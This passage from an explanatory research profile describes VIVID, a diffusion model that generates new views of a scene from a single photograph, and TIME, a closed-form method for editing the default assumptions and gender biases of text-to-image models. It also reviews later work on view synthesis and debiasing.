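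The model consists of two networks of the same type, an encoder that extracts features from the photograph and a decoder that removes noise from the new view. In the decoder's attention layers, the queries come from the new view, while the keys and values come from both the new view and the photograph. A position that should show the corner of a sofa can therefore take most of its information from the same corner in the photograph. A position that shows something outside the photograph's frame has no such match, so the decoder has to rely on the surrounding parts of the new view.

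Elata and colleagues trained both networks together from scratch so that the encoder would learn the features most useful for this task. The encoder also receives the current noise level, so it has to run again at every denoising step. Without this input, it would need to run only once per picture, but early tests without it gave slightly worse results.

Many diffusion models save computation by working in a latent space, a compressed version of the image that a separate network later expands. Elata and colleagues show that compressing and expanding a photograph with Stable Diffusion's network destroys fine details even when the viewpoint stays the same. They therefore work directly with pixels. To limit computation, they use one model to generate the new view at 64 by 64 pixels and a smaller one to enlarge it to 256 by 256, with the full-size photograph as a guide.

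They call this choice crucial, but they did not train a latent version of VIVID for comparison. They cite the damage from compression and the weaker results of earlier latent models, but those models also differ from VIVID in other ways.

### How much geometry the model needs

To test how the camera movement should enter the network, Elata and colleagues trained six versions of the 64-pixel model. The simplest useful version, called pose, receives 20 plain numbers. Twelve describe the rotation and shift between the two cameras, and eight give the focal lengths and image centres. The other encodings contain more geometry:

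- Epipolar attention uses the fact that a point in the new view could lie at any distance from the camera, so its possible positions in the photograph form a line. The attention scores get a learned adjustment that depends on the distance to this line.
- Depth adds an estimate of how far away each point in the photograph is.
- Coordinate warping uses the same estimate to tell the network where each point should move.

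| Camera information | FID (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.75 | 13.39 |
| Epipolar only | 4.14 | 17.43 |
| Pose only | 3.00 | 21.11 |
| Pose and epipolar | 2.87 | 21.15 |
| Pose and depth | 2.99 | 21.29 |
| Pose and coordinates | 3.08 | 21.06 |

Using the 20 numbers nearly halves FID. Epipolar attention improves it by another 0.13, which exceeds the variation between repeated measurements but is hard to see in the pictures. The researchers kept the plain numbers. They conclude that a better generative model matters more than elaborate geometry, at least for the house interiors used in this test.

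### Results on RealEstate10K

For the final model, the researchers doubled the number of images per training step and quadrupled the number of steps. The test used 10,000 pairs of frames from RealEstate10K, a collection of video tours of houses. Mid-range pairs lie 30 to 60 frames apart and long-range pairs 60 to 120. They compared VIVID with GenWarp and PhotoNVS, both latent diffusion models, and GeoGPT, an older model that generates an image piece by piece.

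| Method | FID, mid-range | FID, long-range | PSNR, mid-range | PSNR, long-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIVID | 2.89 | 3.89 | 17.36 | 15.21 |
| GenWarp | 5.91 | 7.38 | 13.43 | 12.10 |
| GeoGPT | 6.43 | 7.22 | 14.06 | 13.13 |
| PhotoNVS | 7.12 | 9.22 | 13.32 | 12.05 |
| Unchanged photograph | 2.58 | 3.00 | 13.12 | 11.91 |

Elata and colleagues write that VIVID improves on the previous best by "more than 24%" in every range and metric. The table supports this for GenWarp, but VIVID's PSNR is only 23% higher than GeoGPT's at mid-range and 16% higher at long range. Percentage differences in PSNR mean little, though, because it is measured in decibels, which are logarithmic. VIVID's mid-range lead of 3.3 decibels over GeoGPT is large, since it corresponds to less than half the squared error.

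The unchanged photograph has the best FID, even though the camera hasn't moved, because it is a real picture. FID alone therefore cannot show that a method solves the task. A joint version of FID corrects for this by comparing pairs of source and target images. At mid-range, the unchanged photograph has a joint FID of 73.76, compared with 10.52 for GenWarp and 6.26 for VIVID.

VIVID beats all three competitors on every measure in the paper, but the exact margins are uncertain because the models had different inputs and training data. GeoGPT had an advantage because it received 3D points computed from the whole scene. GenWarp may have had a disadvantage because its public version, unlike VIVID, was not trained exclusively on RealEstate10K.

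### Simulating camera rotation from single photographs

RealEstate10K consists of compressed videos of 640 by 360 pixels, almost all of house interiors. Varied collections with several views of each scene are hard to make, but single photographs are plentiful. Elata and colleagues found a way to use single photographs for part of the training.

When a camera rotates without changing position, how far a point moves in the picture doesn't depend on its distance from the camera. With the researchers' focal length of 307 pixels for an image 512 pixels wide, a turn of 5 degrees moves the centre of the picture by about 27 pixels. A sideways step of 10 centimetres moves an object at 1 metre by about 31 pixels and one at 10 metres by only 3, and it can uncover things that the photograph doesn't show. A program can therefore compute a rotated view exactly from one photograph, but not a shifted one.

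The training program draws two small random rotations, applies each to the same photograph and crops away the empty edges. One result serves as the source and the other as the target. The photographs came from OpenImages, a varied collection of more than 9 million pictures. The researchers tested three versions of the 64-pixel model on 20 scenes from other datasets:

| Share of training data from single photographs | 0% | 10% | 25% |
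|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 36.14 | 31.98 | 35.27 |
| PSNR | 14.38 | 14.52 | 14.45 |

A share of 10% worked best. The researchers suggest that with 25%, the model may have been trained on too many rotations and too few real camera movements. The gain is mainly in realism, since PSNR rose by only 0.14 decibels, and the test covered only 20 scenes. On RealEstate10K itself, adding the photographs did no noticeable harm and slightly improved FID.

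The trick doesn't teach the model how to shift the camera in unfamiliar kinds of scenes. Scale is another difficulty, because software that reconstructs camera positions from video cannot distinguish a small room from a large one filmed with proportionally larger movements. VIVID generates one view at a time, so two views of the same hidden corner may not match.

### View synthesis after VIVID

Later systems addressed this inconsistency. *Stable Virtual Camera* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presented a diffusion model that accepts any number of photographs and generates up to half a minute of video along a chosen camera path. It first generates widely spaced frames and then fills in the frames between them, so that neighbouring sections share the same reference images.

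In *FrameCrafter*, Wu, Vuong and colleagues (2026) started from a video generator instead, reasoning that videos already show scenes from changing viewpoints. They trained about 1% of its parameters on 1,000 scenes. With six input photographs per scene, the model reached a PSNR of 17.18 on one benchmark, compared with 16.15 for Stable Virtual Camera, which was trained on about 80,000 scenes. VIVID's figures are not comparable because it works from a single photograph.

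Both systems work in a latent space, so VIVID's use of pixels has not become standard. FrameCrafter supports the view that a strong generator matters most, but its camera encoding also mattered. The encoding gives the network a description of the light ray through every pixel. When Wu and colleagues reduced the resolution of this description by ordinary downsampling, PSNR fell from 15.69 to 13.53 in a smaller test. Plain camera numbers may be enough for VIVID because its whole network was trained on the task.

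Another Apple team developed a method for small camera movements that doesn't use diffusion. Mescheder, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second*, described SHARP, which converts a photograph into about 1.2 million coloured, partly transparent 3D blobs in a single pass through a network. A graphics card can then display nearby views at more than 100 frames per second. SHARP suits the small head movements of someone wearing a headset, but not a walk through the scene. Mescheder and colleagues note that diffusion models can generate plausible views from much farther away, including views that don't overlap with the photograph. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSHARP*, extended SHARP to fisheye and panoramic cameras.

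Kawar did not co-author SHARP. Apple's iOS 26 has a related feature that, according to AppleInsider, can turn ordinary photographs into 3D "Spatial Scenes". There is no public evidence that this feature uses VIVID.

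## Changing what an image generator assumes

After Imagic, Kawar turned from editing photographs to editing the image generator. If a user asks Stable Diffusion for "a pack of roses", the roses usually come out red. In *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov call such a default an implicit assumption. Some defaults are useful, but others are outdated or reflect social stereotypes. Their method, TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), changes a chosen default in the model's weights. After an edit that makes roses blue, anyone who asks for roses gets blue ones without mentioning the colour, while a field of poppies stays red. Orgad and Kawar contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at the ICCV conference.

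Researchers had already made similar edits to language models. Belinkov, Kevin Meng, David Bau and Alex Andonian presented a method called ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME treats a layer of the network as a lookup table and rewrites a single entry, such as the name of Seattle's iconic landmark. Each edit changes one fact in one direction only, so the reverse fact, the city where that landmark stands, needs a second edit.

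### New matrices for keys and values

TIME takes a source prompt that leaves an attribute open ("a pack of roses") and a destination prompt that specifies it ("a pack of blue roses"). After the text encoder processes both prompts, the program pairs each source token with the same token in the destination. "Blue" has no match in the source, so the program discards its vector. The colour still has an effect because the encoder gives "roses" a different vector when "blue" comes before it.

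The program then edits the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that produce the keys and values. Let W be either of these matrices, cᵢ the vector of a source token and cᵢ* the vector of its partner. The target output is what the partner gets from the old matrix, vᵢ* = Wcᵢ*. The new matrix W′ minimises

Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term makes the source prompt produce the destination's outputs. The second penalises any change to the matrix, and λ determines how heavily. Setting the derivative to zero gives an exact solution:

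W′ = (λW + Σᵢ vᵢ*cᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The edit therefore needs no training. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and their key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. Editing all of them takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Suppose the matrix is a single weight of 1, the source embedding is 2 and the target output is 3. Before the edit, the output is 2. The formula gives a new weight of (λ + 6)/(λ + 4). With λ = 0.1, the weight is about 1.49 and the output is about 2.98, very close to the target. With λ = 10, the weight is about 1.14 and the output is about 2.29, less than a third of the way from 2 to 3.

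Other prompts pass through the same weight. If an unrelated prompt has an embedding of 1.5, its output rises from 1.5 to 2.23 with λ = 0.1, but only to 1.71 with λ = 10. A small λ helps the edit carry over to related prompts (what Orgad and colleagues call generality), while a large λ limits changes to unrelated prompts (specificity).

In the real model, embeddings are long vectors, so their direction matters too. If the source prompt had just one vector c, the edit would change the output for any other vector u by

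(v* − Wc) · (c·u) / (λ + c·c)

The change is large when u points in a similar direction to c and zero when the two are at right angles. For example, if an edit makes dogs green, c·c is 4, and c·u is 3.2 for "puppy" and 0.8 for "cat", then with λ = 0.1, "puppy" gets 78% of the change intended for "dog" and "cat" gets 20%. With λ = 10, they get 23% and 6%. "Puppy" gets four times as much as "cat" in both cases, because λ scales the edit equally for all prompts. A well-chosen λ may turn puppies green without noticeably changing cats, but this is harder the closer the vectors for "puppy" and "cat" are.

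### Blue roses and green dogs

To test the method, Orgad and colleagues compiled TIMED, a dataset of 147 edits. Each entry has five related prompts whose images should change and five similar ones whose images should not. For the green dog edit, the first group includes "a puppy" and "a chihuahua", and the second includes "a cat" and "a wolf".

TIME cannot teach a model to draw something new, so the researchers kept only the 104 entries for which the unedited model produced the desired images at least 80% of the time when the prompt described them directly. They then generated 24 images per prompt and used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, to decide whether each image fitted the source or the destination. Efficacy is the share of successful images for the edited prompt itself.

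| | Before the edit | After TIME | Unedited model, attribute in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

The edits mostly worked, but they considerably worsened results for similar prompts. Orgad and colleagues write that the model's overall image quality was unaffected, since FID on ordinary photo captions went from 12.67 to 12.10. But FID measures realism, and most of those captions describe subjects far from the edited one, so the score would hardly change if an edit turned a few cats green.

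Changing λ didn't solve the problem. On eight validation entries, raising λ from 0.1 to 100,000 increased specificity from 65.4% to 74.5% but reduced generality from 67.8% to 33.1%. Making many edits at once was harder. When the researchers combined 82 edits in one solution, efficacy was 89% and generality was 75%, but specificity was only 47%.

They also tried fine-tuning the text encoder for the same purpose. This took ten minutes instead of a fraction of a second, gave a worse balance between generality and specificity, and often produced incoherent images.

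### The gender-bias experiment

Stable Diffusion also has default ways of depicting people. The researchers found female figures in only 4% of its images of a CEO. They tried to even out the proportions of male and female figures for 35 professions, taken from a list based on US labour statistics. They left out professions for which the model drew no people, such as accountant, and also left out mover because CLIP couldn't classify the figures in those images.

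For each profession, the destination prompt named the gender that the model rarely showed, as in "a female CEO". A full-strength edit would reverse the stereotype, so the researchers searched for a λ for each profession at which about half the images for a prompt like "a photo of a CEO" showed women. They chose values from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks. They then tested the edited models on five other prompts per profession, such as "a CEO laughing".

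They measured bias as Δ = |F − 50|/50, where F is the percentage of images with female figures. Δ is 0 for an even split and 1 when all the figures are the same gender. The average fell from 0.57 to 0.28 when they edited each profession separately, but only to 0.48 when they edited all 35 at once with a single λ. The table gives the percentage of female figures for six professions.

| Profession | Before | Edited separately | All edited at once |
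|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 4.0 | 35.2 | 33.3 |
| Farmer | 2.4 | 49.6 | 33.3 |
| Lawyer | 28.8 | 61.6 | 50.0 |
| Hairdresser | 72.0 | 53.6 | 66.7 |
| Teacher | 84.8 | 35.2 | 25.0 |
| Housekeeper | 99.2 | 56.0 | 83.3 |

The edit for "teacher" overshot an even split, lowering the share of female teachers from 84.8% to 35.2%, but this still counts as an improvement because the new figure is closer to 50%. The share of female nurses fell only from 100% to 92%.

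Eight professions were already close to balance, with a Δ of at most 0.2, and six of these became less balanced. The share of women among designers, for example, fell from 52% to 33.6%. The gains came from strongly skewed professions, so it would make sense to leave the balanced ones alone.

Prompt wording may explain some of the overshooting. The researchers chose λ using one phrasing, but the unedited model's proportions vary widely between phrasings. It drew women in 36% of images for "a painting of a baker" and 76% for "a baker in the workplace".

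Edits to one profession also affected others, especially those with the same stereotype. Making the model show more female software developers also made it show more female CEOs. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether this is a fault, but it makes several professions hard to balance together. Prompts that specified a gender still worked in most cases. After edits that made the model show more men in a profession, it produced a woman when asked for one 99.7% of the time, compared with 100% before. A model edited to balance "physician" drew only women for "a pregnant doctor". A system that added "male" or "female" to prompts at random would not do this reliably.

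The experiment treats gender as binary. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that this may marginalise non-binary people, but they were wary of introducing new stereotypes about how non-binary people look. The 50% target is also a choice. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, instead compare generated images with the US workforce, where 87% of registered nurses are women. TIME's 92% for nurses is close to that figure, although it is a near-total failure when measured by Δ.

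Using CLIP as the judge is another weakness, because its own errors and stereotypes can affect the count. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) defends a limited use of such classifiers because a generated figure has no gender identity to get wrong, only a perceived gender to measure. The practice still reinforces gender norms, though. Some evidence also suggests that automatic judges can be accurate enough. In *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between bias ratings by the language model GPT-4o and by people. However, GPT-4o is much newer than the version of CLIP used to judge TIME.

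### Protecting other concepts

TIME's penalty treats all changes to a matrix alike, whichever prompts they affect. Orgad and Belinkov soon addressed this with Rohit Gandikota and others. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the penalty with a list of concepts to protect:

Σ_edited ‖W′cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_protected ‖W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ‖²

The second sum is small when the protected concepts keep their old outputs. This problem also has an exact solution. TIME is the special case in which the protected list contains one vector for each coordinate instead of real concepts.

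To balance professions, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) edits the model, generates test images and uses CLIP to count the genders. It then adjusts the strength of each edit and repeats. Once a profession is close enough to the target, UCE adds it to the protected list. On 35 professions, average bias was 0.67 in the original model, 0.44 with TIME and 0.22 with UCE. TIME with a protected list reached 0.31, so the list accounts for somewhat more than half of UCE's advantage over TIME, and the gradual adjustment accounts for the rest.

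UCE can also balance more than two categories and remove concepts such as an artist's style. Removal can be incomplete, and removing too many concepts damages unrelated images. Bias remains a problem when words are combined. In the researchers' tests, "person" produced 50% men, but "successful person" produced 88%.

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) returned to an approach closer to ROME, rewriting one layer of the text encoder and leaving the cross-attention layers unchanged. On TIMED, it had an efficacy of 98.2% and a generality of 88.0%, compared with 83.2% and 64.1% for TIME. Specificity was only slightly better, at 79.2% against 76.0%. The scores it reports for TIME differ from those in the original TIME paper by five to eight percentage points, probably in large part because Arad and colleagues used a different version of CLIP as the judge. Small differences in score are therefore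 weak evidence that one editing method is better than another.

ReFACT's clearest advantage is that it can make a wider range of edits. TIME needs two prompts that share words, so it isn't designed for an edit such as changing the Prince of Wales from Charles to William. ReFACT also made 90 edits in sequence with almost no loss of performance. But it sometimes changes too much. When Arad and colleagues edited a facial feature, ReFACT altered the rest of the face more than TIME did.

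### Editing and debiasing in 2025 and 2026

Later tests showed that weight edits change more of the picture than intended. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured gender bias with a metric calculated in the same way as Δ. The bias fell from 0.71 to 0.34 for simple prompts, but only to 0.49 when the prompts also described a background. When they asked for a successful man with his house, edits meant to vary the man's race also changed the house, linking some racial groups with run-down housing.

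Their alternative, Entanglement-Free Attention, leaves the original weights unchanged. For each image, the program picks a gender at random, and a small added network determines where in the picture to apply it. This reduced bias to 0.06 and changed the background much less. The task is easier than TIME's because the random choice already guarantees an even split, whereas TIME needs a single change to the weights that produces women from about half of all random starts.

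Lee and Kim (2026), in *DebFilter*, also make their changes during generation. They add a fixed vector to the profession's embedding for a chosen share of the images. They report less bias than with TIME or UCE on selected professions. Bias fell from 1.00 to 0.05 for mechanics but rose from 0.32 to 0.42 for hairdressers.

Such methods allow finer control, but someone who runs a public model on their own computer can leave them out. An edit to the weights stays in the model, an advantage that matters most to companies or developers who release a model and can't control how others use it.

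In newer models that handle text and images in one network, edits that change the model's text answers often fail to change its images. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, used language-model editing methods to teach three such models new facts, for instance that apples are blue. They then asked for pictures without mentioning the new fact. In the combination of model and editing method with the best image results, the edit succeeded in 76% of text tests but only 18.5% of image tests. Having the model write out the relevant fact before drawing raised image success by up to 18.6 percentage points. The edits were often too weak, or pointed in the wrong direction, by the time they reached the part of the model that generates images. TIME avoids this difficulty by editing the layers where text enters the image generator, but some of the newer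 models have no separate layers of this kind.

Image generators still have strong defaults. Gupta and Brown used four versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations. The share of men was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in version 2.1, 81.0% in SDXL and 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Even in occupations historically associated with women, 57.6% of the people shown were male.

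Commercial models can have opposite gender defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used four neutral phrases such as "a person" and found that Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. More than 95% of the figures from each model appeared white. With GPT Image 1.5, "a human being" produced 99.2% men and "someone" 72.5% women. As in the baker example, a change in wording can reverse the default, so balancing a model on a single phrasing is not enough.

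### Funding and the link to AI alignment

TIME's acknowledgements list "an AI Alignment grant from Open Philanthropy", a US grantmaker, and a grant from the regranting programme of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. They also list the Israel Science Foundation, Israel's Council for Higher Education and two fellowships. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, a broad description that covers changing a model's unwanted assumptions. The paper discusses outdated information, social bias and fictional worlds for games, but not dangers from advanced AI.

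The acknowledgements don't specify which grant supported which author. The UCE paper, which Kawar did not co-author, acknowledges Open Philanthropy support for Orgad and Belinkov, so the alignment grant for TIME may have come through them.

Kawar doesn't appear to have discussed AI risk or governance in any public talk, post or interview, and Kawar's homepage mentions neither. The funding is not evidence of Kawar's own views.
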